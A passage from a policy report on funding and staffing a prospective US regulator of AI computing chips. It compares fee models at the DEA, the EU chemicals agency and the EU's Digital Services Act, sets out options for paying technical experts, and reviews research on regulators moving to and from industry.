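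Fee income has not protected the DEA from federal budget rules either. The first $15 million of fees each year goes to the Treasury rather than the programme. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Request Compared to FY 2025 Actuals and FY 2026 Enacted*, the account stood at $650 million in 2025 and $669.7 million in 2026, but automatic budget cuts took about $37 million and $38 million in those years. The cuts restricted the programme without reducing registrants' fees.

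### A chemicals agency whose fees dried up

The European Chemicals Agency runs the EU's register of industrial chemicals. Companies paid it a one-off fee when they registered a substance, and the law set a series of registration deadlines, the last in May 2018. Fee income was high while companies were filling the register. The agency then had to plan for a sharp drop in that income from 2019, although its spending was expected to stay fairly stable.

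The agency kept a budget of about €130 million and a staff of about 570 in both 2018 and 2019, according to the European Court of Auditors. A subsidy from the EU budget balanced its accounts, so it came to depend more on governments just as its work shifted from receiving files to checking them. It later proposed more predictable funding, according to HBW Insight's *ECHA Underscores Need For New Funding To Improve Functioning Of REACH, CLP*. *Advancing REACH* (2019), a report from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, included the option of turning the one-off fee into an annual charge.

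A compute regulator would face the same problem if it charged for each chip only at purchase. Its income would be high during a building boom and fall when companies bought fewer chips, but it would still have to monitor the chips already installed. If the invented regulator raised its whole $105 million this way and purchases halved, it would lose $52.5 million while the number of chips on its registry kept growing.

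The chemicals agency also charged smaller companies less. According to a European Parliament record on Parltrack, the agency later checked and found that about 55% of micro, small and medium-sized companies had misstated their size and paid too little. If it picked suspicious cases to check, the share among all small companies would be lower. The agency explained that the law gave it no power to demand financial documents before registration and only 21 days to assess a file. A compute regulator should be able to ask for proof before it grants a discount.

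### The EU's fee for large online platforms

The companies that pay fees under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, are more like those a compute regulator would charge. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines and charges their owners an annual fee. At the end of 2025 there were 24 such services, and some companies owned several.

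The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out a calculation much like the capped one above. The Commission estimates its supervision costs for the next year and divides them among the services by number of users. It caps each provider's total at 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. It then divides any amount above the cap among the other providers, and repeats this until it has allocated the full cost.

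Because the cap depends on profit, a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reported that X, Amazon and Snapchat would contribute almost nothing. According to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok launch legal case against EC over Digital Services Act* (2024), Meta complained that loss-making companies could have many users or cause a lot of regulatory work and still leave others to pay a disproportionate share. The complaint seems fair, though Meta had an obvious interest in making it.

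It matters even more for AI, where companies can spend heavily on computing for years before they make a profit. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If the accounts of its owner, OpenAI, show a loss for 2025, the cap on its first fee would be zero and the other providers would cover its share. A compute regulator with a cap based on profit could charge nothing to the companies training the largest models.

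The Commission also had trouble counting users. Companies used different methods, and some kept theirs confidential, so the Commission made its own estimates using data from two analytics firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached the method to the individual fee decisions. TikTok and Meta sued, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled their fees for 2023.

In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union ruled against the Commission only because the counting method was an essential part of the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court accepted that the Commission could apply one method to everybody and use outside data, and it did not decide whether the method treated some platforms unfairly. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the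 judgment became final, because immediate refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision.

The Commission appealed the Meta ruling on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. It also appealed the TikTok ruling, and the 12-month period cannot begin while those appeals continue. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) listed both among eleven pending court cases about the fee at the end of March 2026. Six of the eleven concerned the 2025 fee, and Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat had also sued.

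Even so, the Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025, and every provider paid by the deadline. It had overestimated its costs for that year, collecting €58.2 million in 2024 but spending only €42.6 million of it, partly because it hired staff later than planned. The rules require it to take the surplus of almost €15.7 million into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

### Universities, start-ups and other small holders

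If Congress set a low registration threshold, a chip registry would cover universities, hospitals and start-ups as well as large cloud companies. Charging the smaller holders would hardly be worth the trouble. If 2,000 of them each paid the hypothetical regulator $500 a year, they would provide $1 million, less than 1% of its fee income, and billing and collection would use up some of that.

Small holders could register for free, so that the registry stays complete. The simplest way is to give every owner the same free allowance. With an allowance of 10,000 chips of a standard speed, an owner of 9,000 would pay nothing and an owner of 11,000 would pay for only 1,000. A company's bill would not jump when its holdings passed the allowance, and the regulator, unlike the chemicals agency, would not have to verify the company's turnover or staff numbers. The regulator would have to add up the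 holdings of companies under common ownership, because otherwise a large owner could split its chips among subsidiaries and claim the allowance many times.

Many small companies rent computing power, and cloud companies would probably pass the fee on to them, but the effect on prices should be tiny. A chip rented out at $2 an hour all year earns $17,520, so a fee of $21 would add about 0.1% to the price.

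Paperwork could be a bigger burden than the fee. A company told the DEA that a wholesaler storing two kinds of regulated product in one warehouse had to register and pay twice. A compute regulator could avoid such duplication by giving each owner one registration for all its sites and by accepting the chip records the owner already keeps for export controls.

### Safeguards to put in the fee law

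The law should fix the base, the cap and who pays any amount above the cap. It should also require the regulator to publish its method for measuring capacity as a binding rule before it sends the first bill. The DEA and the European Commission both had to defend fees in court because they had not properly explained or adopted an essential part of the calculation. In both cases the judges let the fees continue while the agency fixed the problem. Congress should not count on future courts doing the same, and could require companies to pay first and claim a refund if they win in court.

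A multi-year budget would help the regulator hire people for long projects and give companies fewer occasions to lobby over the total. The Commission's 2025 costs were 27% below its forecast, and a new compute regulator could easily overestimate its costs too if it struggled to recruit. The law should therefore let the regulator carry unspent money forward, within limits, and require it to publish the difference between forecast and actual costs each year.

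Some of that money should go into a reserve. Six months' fee income would give the invented regulator $52.5 million, enough to replace A's uncapped fee for 15 months. Adding 10% to every bill would build the reserve in five years. Congress would need to prevent the reserve from being spent elsewhere and exempt it from automatic cuts, because the patent office and the DEA have both lost the use of fees they had already collected.

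Public money should pay for enforcement, including searches for unregistered chips, investigations that follow a tip-off, and court cases. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, argued in its *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Act* (2023) that providers should not pay for action against other providers' violations. Tax funding also means that a company under investigation cannot complain that it is paying for its own prosecution.

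Public funding tends to fall behind once fees are available. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) shows that the FDA's appropriations rose by about 2% between 2021 and 2026, while its fee income rose by more than 30%. The drug fee law's baseline for public funding has not made appropriations keep pace with fees. Copying that baseline for a compute regulator would also be risky, because if Congress cut the public money, the fees could stop too. A safer rule would set a target share for public money, 30% in the invented example, and have the regulator report publicly when Congress falls short. Because one Congress cannot bind the next, this safeguard would rely more on public embarrassment than on legal force.

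Congress could make it harder for companies to bargain over targets, as drug companies do with the FDA, by giving the fee no expiry date and setting the targets in a separate process. Companies would still have useful input on how the formula works, and could give it in published comments that anyone can answer.

Fines should go to the Treasury. If the regulator kept them, it would have a financial reason to punish, and its budget would depend on how many violations it found. CCIA Europe was concerned that the EU's draft rules did not use fines to reduce later fees. Doing so would give companies a direct financial interest in cases against their competitors, even if the aim were to reward compliance. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, more than twice the fees it charged all providers that year. If that fine had been used to reduce fees, X's competitors could have paid nothing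 for about two years. The DEA also keeps penalties separate from fees. When a drug company suggested much higher fees for registrants with a history of violations, the agency replied that the law already provided separate penalties.

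## Hiring chip and machine-learning experts on public pay

Even a regulator with a secure income has to hire people who can judge whether a company's account of its computing is true. According to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, almost all the experts needed to govern frontier AI work for the companies that regulators would oversee, and higher private-sector pay makes them hard to recruit. A thinly staffed agency is more exposed to information capture.

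### Five kinds of expertise

| Skill | What the regulator needs it for | Where the experts work | How scarce they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training | Judging whether a declared training run is plausible | A few AI developers and cloud companies | Scarcest |
| Chip architecture and firmware | Rating chips' speed and detecting tampering | Chip designers and a few security firms | Very scarce |
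| Data-centre networks and power | Estimating how many chips can work together on one job | Cloud companies, builders and electricity suppliers | In demand, but a larger pool |
| Security | Protecting the registry and company secrets | Many industries, the military and intelligence agencies | In demand, but a larger pool |
| Material accounting | Reconciling records and planning spot checks | Nuclear agencies, national laboratories and audit firms | A small pool, but easier to train |

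People who have run large training jobs are probably the hardest to find. They can judge whether the recomputation a company reports is normal for its model and hardware. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, so an engineer who left a developer two years ago may not know how it trains models now.

Experts in firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, are nearly as hard to hire. A regulator that relies on chips to report their own identity or location has to check that nobody has altered the firmware. Manufacturers keep much of the design secret, so few outsiders have the necessary experience.

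Network engineers are easier to find because every large cloud company employs many of them. They matter because 50,000 chips with slow connections are much less useful for a single training run than the same number with fast connections. An inspector who understands the cabling and switches can estimate a site's capabilities without seeing the owner's logs.

Material accounting depends more on statistics than on knowledge of AI. For example, if 1% of the chips on a site's register are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen chips from the register has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. A good auditor could learn to plan that check fairly quickly, so the regulator can keep its highest salaries for people with skills it cannot teach.

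### Salaries and shares

| Employer | Recent salary, without bonuses or shares | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| US General Schedule, the standard federal scale | Up to $197,200 in 2026 | None |
| US financial regulators | More than $250,000 in some senior posts | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 adverts for technical staff | None |
| EU AI Office, contract posts | Roughly €4,000 to €8,000 a month before allowances | None |
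| Nvidia, senior engineers | $184,000 to $356,500 across two grades in 2025 adverts | Yes |
| Google, staff software engineers | About $200,000 to $300,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, research engineers | From about $315,000 in many 2025 adverts | Yes |

Comparisons that use the General Schedule ceiling make federal pay look more competitive than it is, because most engineers would start well below the ceiling. A post at grade 13, a common level for an experienced specialist, starts at about $122,000 in Washington. A federal salary at the ceiling overlaps with the lower part of the Nvidia and Google ranges, so the gap in salary alone is modest for some chip and network engineers. It is much larger for people who train frontier models.

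Shares greatly widen the gap between private and public pay. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to company figures reported by the Wall Street Journal. A few very large awards can pull up an average, and shares in a private company can lose value before an employee can sell them. But even a tenth of that amount would equal most of a senior federal salary. A specialist who joined the regulator might also have to give up unvested shares.

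A regulator needs engineers who have kept a large training run going and can recognise an odd explanation. There are many more of these engineers than star researchers, and the regulator does not need the few stars who received offers worth more than $100 million in 2025.

The UK institute pays more without rewriting the civil service scale by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary salary. At the top grade, the allowance adds about £76,000 to a salary of £69,000. The total is roughly $190,000, close to the American ceiling.

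WIRED reported in 2024 that regulators could not afford AI experts. That report is now mostly useful as history, because private pay has since risen a great deal and some public bodies have changed what they offer.

### What higher pay would cost

The invented regulator from the discussion of fees has 300 staff and a budget of $150 million. Suppose that 60 of the staff are specialists and each would need another $300,000 a year to match private pay:

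60 × $300,000 = $18 million, or 12% of the budget

That is affordable, depending on which part of private pay the regulator tries to match. The next table starts from the 2026 General Schedule ceiling of $197,200. It leaves out pension contributions and payroll taxes, which might add a fifth or more to the cost of the salary increases.

| What the regulator tries to match | Extra per specialist | Total for 60 | Share of budget |
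|---|---|---|---|
| The Vice President's official salary, $292,300 | $95,100 | $5.7 million | 3.8% |
| A research engineer's salary at Anthropic, $315,000 | $117,800 | $7.1 million | 4.7% |
| The top of Nvidia's advertised senior range, $356,500 | $159,300 | $9.6 million | 6.4% |
| OpenAI's average stock-based pay, with no rise in salary | $1,500,000 | $90 million | 60% |

The regulator could come close to matching developers' salaries for less than the $18 million in the first calculation, but it could not match their stock-based pay. Giving just ten specialists OpenAI's average stock-based pay would cost $15 million a year. The regulator would do better to look for people who have already made money from shares, who dislike working for a developer, or who want a few years of public work.

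The June House draft would have capped pay at the Vice President's salary, which makes that salary the most useful line in the table. That cap would close about four-fifths of the gap between the federal ceiling and Anthropic's $315,000. If the companies covered the whole $5.7 million through a fee on 5 million chips, they would pay $1.14 a chip. They might reasonably object to the regulator's powers, but they would have little reason to object to the cost of competent staff.

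### Legal routes to higher pay

Some special hiring powers speed up recruitment but don't change pay. Direct-hire authority, for example, lets a US agency skip the usual ranking of applicants. "Excepted service" posts fall outside the normal competitive process, and their pay depends on the law that creates them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends both routes, along with competitive pay, for an expanded CAISI.

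An ordinary federal hire takes about 100 days on average, and the July FRONTIER Act gave its new office 180 days to write the main rules. If the office had started recruiting a specialist on the first day, that person would have arrived with about 80 days left, or fewer if the job needed a security clearance.

Agencies can already raise pay somewhat without a new law. A recruitment bonus can add 25% of salary for each year that someone agrees to serve, for up to four years. A specialist at the General Schedule ceiling could receive another $49,300 a year, for a total of $246,500, which is about halfway between that ceiling and the Vice President's salary. Agencies can also request "critical pay" for exceptional experts, normally up to $253,100, but the law allows only 800 such posts across the government.

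These powers help only if managers use them, and the NRC barely used the ones Congress gave it in 2024. New pay systems can also take a long time to build. Congress authorised a special one for cybersecurity staff at the Department of Homeland Security in 2014, but the department did not launch it until November 2021. An AI regulator with a similar delay would miss most of what it was meant to oversee.

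A separate pay scale for the whole agency seems the best permanent solution. Congress let the main banking regulators set their own pay in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, and gave the SEC similar freedom in 2002. These agencies publish their pay bands and try to keep their pay comparable. Staff know what they can earn, and managers do not need special permission for each recruit.

High public salaries can attract political attention. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board had paid its chair more than $670,000, but the SEC cut the chair's salary by about half when it approved the board's 2026 budget.

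### Hiring powers in the AI bills

The June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a U.S. House of Representatives text, would let the Commerce Secretary appoint scientists, engineers and other professionals to CAISI without following the usual laws on appointments, staff numbers, job grades and pay. Their basic pay could reach the Vice President's rate. This appears to mean the official rate, not the lower amount the Vice President actually receives, which Congress has frozen for years.

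At that rate, a specialist would earn $39,200 more than the Commerce Secretary. This is legal, and sensible if the job needs it, but some managers may find it hard to approve. Paying 60 people the maximum would cost $17.5 million in salaries, more than CAISI's entire appropriation, which a fact sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026) puts at $15 million. The power to pay such salaries would therefore do little unless Congress also funded them.

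The draft would also lift a limit on expert appointments at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. NIST's director can currently appoint no more than 15 critical technical experts under the relevant law, and CAISI competes with the rest of NIST for those places. CAISI's own hiring power would expire after three years, along with the section that created it, but the change to NIST's limit is in a different law and would remain.

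The draft's main weakness is how much it leaves to one politician. A Commerce Secretary who chose the specialists and set their pay one by one could reward people who gave convenient answers. Published pay bands and a hiring panel of career staff would reduce this risk at little cost. The draft does require CAISI's director to report staffing gaps to Congress every year and suggest ways to fill them, including fellowships and rotations from industry.

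The draft did not offer pay above the General Schedule in every case. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a separate power for the Labor Department to hire up to 20 AI experts at grade 15, the top of the ordinary scale. That may be enough to attract economists who study AI and jobs, but probably not people who can audit a training run.

On 25 June, a House Science panel advanced a separate bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act then dropped the special hiring power and relied on a new office instead of CAISI. That was a step backwards, because the new office would have had to compete for the same experts on ordinary federal pay.

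The three bills under discussion in December would need different numbers of experts. The SAFE AI Act would need the most, because it is the only one that relies on government evaluators instead of private verifiers. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Both powers depend on measurements that are still immature.

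Neither that comparison nor the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office discusses pay. Rep. Don Beyer said in the announcement that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the SAFE AI text, so its hiring terms could change.

The effect of a staff shortage depends on what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The framework would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release, but the developer could release it anyway if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry out the evaluations. A developer in a hurry would then benefit from an understaffed CAISI. Under the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, a shortage would delay releases, giving the same developer a reason to support hiring.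 The developer might also press the regulator to approve models with less scrutiny, but Congress would at least hear about the shortage.

### Staff losses at existing bodies

In mid-2026, CAISI lost its director, Chris Fall, and the researcher Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models from human feedback. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute, and later joined Anthropic. It is unclear how much pay contributed to these departures. Changes of name, purpose and political leadership could drive people out even if the pay were good.

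The Bureau of Industry and Security has had similar trouble. Matthew Borman, a career official with decades of experience in export controls, left in early 2025. That August, Reuters reported that turmoil at the agency had left thousands of licence applications stuck. Higher salaries might have helped the Bureau replace experienced staff, but they would not have fixed its management. The NRC lost about 500 staff while its budget grew, which also suggests that more money alone does not solve staffing problems.

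The British institute has done better at recruiting. It has built a technical staff of more than 100 and hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. The technical allowance probably helped, but the institute also had a budget of about £66 million a year, early access to models and a clear research mission, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from pay. A US regulator that copied only the allowance might not recruit as well.

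The EU AI Office has mainly struggled to grow fast enough. It had about 125 staff in 2025, spread across research funding and industrial policy as well as regulation. Many specialist posts are contract jobs limited to six years. The EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, and an engineer hired to prepare for them may have to leave just as the office gains experience in using those powers.

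### Other ways to get expertise

Higher pay will not fill every post, so the regulator will probably need several remedies. The costs below are for the invented regulator. All but the first rest on rough assumptions: $50,000 to recruit each replacement, $70,000 a year for each student, and $450,000 to $500,000 for a year of an outside specialist's time, including overhead.

| Remedy | Yearly cost | Effect on independence |
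|---|---|---|
| Special pay for 60 specialists | $5.7 million | Good, if a minister cannot set pay person by person |
| Four-year terms for the same 60 | $750,000 for 15 replacements | Mixed, because everyone will soon need another job |
| Scholarships for 20 new students a year on two-year courses | $2.8 million | Good, because few graduates have ties to the companies |
| Twenty specialists at national laboratories | $9 million | Fairly good, but the laboratories work with chip companies |
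| Twenty contractors | $10 million | Poor, if they also work for the companies |
| AI tools | Depends on use | Poor, if the regulator relies on one developer's model |

Fixed terms suit people who want to serve for a few years and then return to technical work. The US defence research agency DARPA hires its programme managers this way, usually for three to five years. In December 2025 the US government launched the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two years, on salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Its partner companies, which include Nvidia and OpenAI, may hire people when their terms end. The prospect of those jobs helps with recruitment but gives staff a reason to stay on good terms with firms they might inspect. Limits on later jobs can reduce this problem, though von Knebel warns that they may put off good applicants.

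A two-year term is also rather short for an inspector. If getting a clearance and learning the job takes six months, a quarter of the term has passed before the inspector is fully useful. A four-year term would reduce that to an eighth, and staggered terms would prevent a whole team from leaving at once.

Scholarships are a cheap but slow way to recruit experts. Under the CyberCorps programme, the US government pays for students' cybersecurity education, and they then work in government for about as long as they were funded. A similar programme could train people in chip security and compute accounting, but its graduates would have no experience of a frontier training run.

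The government also has to provide jobs for the students it funds. In 2025 federal hiring freezes left some CyberCorps graduates unable to find a qualifying job and worried that they would have to repay their scholarships. The compute regulator should reserve posts before it recruits students. The June House draft included AI scholarships through the National Science Foundation, but the summary from Congresswoman Trahan's office does not mention a duty to work for the government.

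National laboratories may be the best source of experts in the first year. Contractors run most of them, so their staff are not paid on the General Schedule. Few other public institutions have people who know both large computers and inspection. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer has more than 37,000 accelerator chips, and several laboratories have long experience with nuclear material accounting.

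The laboratories are not entirely independent of industry. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle that would include a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Laboratory staff who depend on Nvidia for that project should not lead an inspection of Nvidia. The regulator would also need a budget for the laboratories' work, because the June draft generally required payment for the use of laboratory resources in its AI testing programme.

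**Contractors** can start quickly and are useful for occasional jobs, such as taking apart a suspicious chip, but they are a poor substitute for permanent staff. The June draft would have required contractors, consultants and other temporary fellows doing AI work to certify that they would not perform inherently governmental functions, meaning decisions that only officials should make. An official would still have to sign off on a contractor's findings, and the signature would add little if the official could not follow the analysis.

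von Knebel makes a related point about outside expertise in general: if an agency does not build up its own knowledge, it can become more dependent over time. The regulator could require contractors to hand over their code and methods, train permanent staff, and disclose work for any company on the registry. Khan also notes that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

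AI tools could reduce the number of people the regulator needs by matching chip makers' sales records to the registry, looking for chips that appear at two sites, and estimating how much computing a declared training run should have used. At first, they would probably save more clerical work than specialist work, because specialists would still have to investigate discrepancies and defend the findings in court.

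Regulated companies make the leading models, so a regulator that used one developer's online service to analyse a rival's training logs would be sending trade secrets to a competitor. It could avoid this by running an openly available model on government computers, though that model might be somewhat less capable. For important findings, the regulator could compare the results of models from different developers and have its own staff repeat a sample of the analysis by hand.

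If such tools let the invented regulator employ 50 specialists instead of 60, all at the Vice President's rate, it would save $2.9 million in salaries. That is about 60% of the cost of raising the remaining 50 from the General Schedule ceiling to that rate. The computing bill would offset some of the saving. The regulator should cut the ten jobs only after the tools have worked well in several real inspections, because it would struggle to hire the ten people back.

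## Rules for staff who move between regulator and industry

Most people who can audit a large training run have worked for a company the regulator would oversee, and many will want to work for one again. Banning all moves between the regulator and industry would leave the regulator short of experts, so Congress has to decide which moves to restrict, for how long and for which staff. Researchers have studied this "revolving door" at several agencies, and their findings conflict.

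### Two predictions

An official who hopes for an industry job may go easy on possible employers. Economists call this rent-seeking, or quid pro quo if the two sides exchange favours. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, while an official can learn what companies reward by watching whom they hire. Ordinary anti-corruption measures, such as whistleblower protection, therefore have little to detect.

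The same ambition could also make officials stricter. A company under investigation wants a lawyer who knows how investigators win, and an official can show that knowledge by bringing difficult cases. Researchers call this the human capital or "regulatory schooling" hypothesis. In a less comforting version, officials favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for people who understand them.

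Officials may favour firms that could later hire them (rent-seeking), or they may enforce strictly to show those firms their skill. Both hypotheses predict that many officials will move to industry, so counting departures cannot show which motive is stronger. If rent-seeking is stronger, officials should favour the firms that later hire them, especially while those firms are recruiting, and fewer should leave for industry when enforcement is strict. If showing skill is stronger, the officials who leave should have tougher enforcement records than those who stay, and companies should hire more of them during a crackdown.

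### Evidence from lawyers, patent examiners and bank supervisors

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced 336 lawyers at the SEC who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally. They did not count wins, because 93% of the cases settled.

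deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the agency had been tougher while in government. Compared with joining the median firm for such work, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages in their SEC cases, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Abler lawyers may both win more and get better jobs, though the result held after adjusting for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving. There were also some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

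The main weakness is that the data start when the SEC files a case. A lawyer who persuaded colleagues to drop an investigation would not appear in them. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, made a similar point in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C.* His group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation.

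The best evidence of leniency toward future employers comes from the patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The lower estimate comes from comparing each examiner's decisions across firms, after adjusting for some firms being more successful with every examiner.

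An examiner might simply like working with a firm that submits good applications, so Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several further tests:

- Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old universities, but those who stayed at the patent office did not.
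- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality.

The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not have produced these results by picking easy cases.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators. More of them left for industry when and where enforcement was heavy. If supervisors were going easy on banks in return for jobs, we would expect more to leave when and where enforcement was light. However, total departures cannot show how any one supervisor treated a future employer, and Lucca and colleagues call this part of their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent".

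*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines financial firms that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors might have expected either favours or good advice. Over the next quarter, the volatility specific to the firm's shares fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firm reduced its borrowing relative to its assets. Firms therefore seem more likely to have been paying for help with their risks than for favours. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or smaller fines around the time of a hire, but they could study only public enforcement, and bank supervisors do much of their work in private.

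Under US law, officials whose basic pay exceeds a set threshold may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after leaving. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined about 22 million yearly pay records of serving officials from 2004 to 2021 and found an unusual cluster of salaries just below the threshold at 33 of 166 agencies. It estimates that 49% of staff at those agencies respond to the incentive to stay below the threshold, although only 4.3% were ever within $5,000 below it. *Sorting for K Street* (Wirsching) found a similar cluster among congressional staff, who have their own pay threshold.

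The SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2014, and its salaries clustered below the salary threshold only after that. Lawyers just above the threshold, whose job prospects outside government had worsened, then brought more enforcement actions than those just below it. This suggests the hope of an industry job had made some of them lenient. But after the change only about 6% of the lawyers near the threshold were above it, and those who accepted the restriction may have been planning a long government career anyway.

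### Staff who arrive from industry

The studies above mostly concern people leaving government, but a new compute regulator would first have to deal with hiring people from industry. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) studies SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. Many had come from the large audit firms, and some reviewed companies that their old firm had audited.

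*Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that SEC teams that included a reviewer with a revolving-door tie to the company flagged errors in 16% to 19% of reviews, compared with 32% for teams without one. The gap was widest in a reviewer's first three to five years and then began to shrink. The SEC seemed to keep new reviewers away from companies they had ties to, but only briefly. Their chance of being assigned to one was 3% in the first year and 25% in the second.

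These reviewers had no stake in the companies and often no continuing link to the audit firm. Toynbee suspects that the bias was unconscious. But deHaan and colleagues found no difference between SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not, though their sample for this comparison was small. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior federal regulators who had moved between the public and private sectors enforced more strictly than those who had not.

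### Why the findings differ

*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on departing SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that the effects vary by agency. That seems right, and the kind of decision probably matters even more than the agency.

A patent examiner can please a law firm that might later hire them by granting its clients' applications. The examiner's managers rarely look closely at the decision, and the firm sees the examiner's name on every letter. An SEC trial lawyer works in public against skilled opponents, so a weak performance would not impress future employers. Bank supervisors fall in between because they work in private but usually in teams.

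A compute regulator would employ people in both positions. A reviewer who accepts a company's explanation for missing compute resembles the patent examiner, because the decision is technical and private and the company knows who made it. A lawyer who takes the company to court resembles the SEC's trial lawyers. The regulator should therefore apply strict rules to its technical reviewers, including fairly junior ones, and not only to its leaders.

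### Drug enforcement officials and the opioid crisis

In 2005 the DEA began cracking down on companies that shipped suspicious quantities of opioid painkillers. A Washington Post investigation, carried by the Anchorage Daily News as *Key officials switch sides from DEA to pharmaceutical industry* (2016), found that drug companies and their law firms had since hired at least 42 DEA officials, 31 of them directly from the division that regulated the industry.

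The division's civil cases then fell from 131 in 2011 to 40 in 2014, and its orders to suspend shipments immediately fell from 65 to nine, as reported in HealthExec's *Fewer physicians, pharmacies faced DEA investigations as opioid addictions grew*. Former DEA and Justice Department officials working for the industry had pressed for a softer approach, according to the Post's earlier investigation, which ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *Drug Enforcement Agency retreats in its war on opioids* (2016).

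The case shows that companies recruited heavily from their regulator and that some recruits used what they knew against its policy, but not that the 42 officials had been lenient with companies before they left. The hiring followed a crackdown, when companies would also have needed experts to help them comply. Consumerist's *Did Big Pharma Hire Dozens Of DEA Officials To Reduce Scrutiny* (2016) also raised the possibility that companies wanted these people out of law enforcement. If so, the best officials would be most likely to receive offers, and the regulator would lose them even if they had done nothing wrong.

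The hires may also explain only part of the decline. Joseph Rannazzisi, who ran the division, said the deputy attorney general called him to a meeting in 2012 to rebuke him for pursuing the industry, so some of the pressure came through political superiors. A 2016 law made it harder for the DEA to suspend shipments, but a spokesman for Senator Orrin Hatch said the agency had helped with the wording and had not opposed the bill in the end. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How the drug industry derailed the DEA's war on painkillers* (2017) reported the spokesman's reply and the industry's argument that doctors had caused the crisis by overprescribing.

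In a later case, Louis Milione left the DEA, spent four years as a consultant to drug companies, and returned in 2021 as the agency's second-in-command. *DEA official resigns amid reports of previous Big Pharma consulting work* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by PBS, reported that one of his clients had been a distributor facing DEA sanctions. The Independent's *Revolving door redux* reported that he went back to the same consulting firm after stepping down.

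The DEA took four years to decide whether to revoke that distributor's registration, and only after the Associated Press asked questions did it tell the company that it would, according to National Criminal Justice Association's *DEA Stalled Discipline of Opioid Distributor for Years*. The delay does not prove that Milione influenced the case, but the public had no easy way to rule that out. A published record of the cases he had to stay away from would have helped both him and the agency.

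### Moves between governments and AI companies

Many people have moved between governments and AI, chip or cloud companies since 2024. The governments or companies involved announced most of the moves in this table, and major news outlets reported the others. None of these moves is evidence of misconduct.

| Person | Government post | Company post | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|
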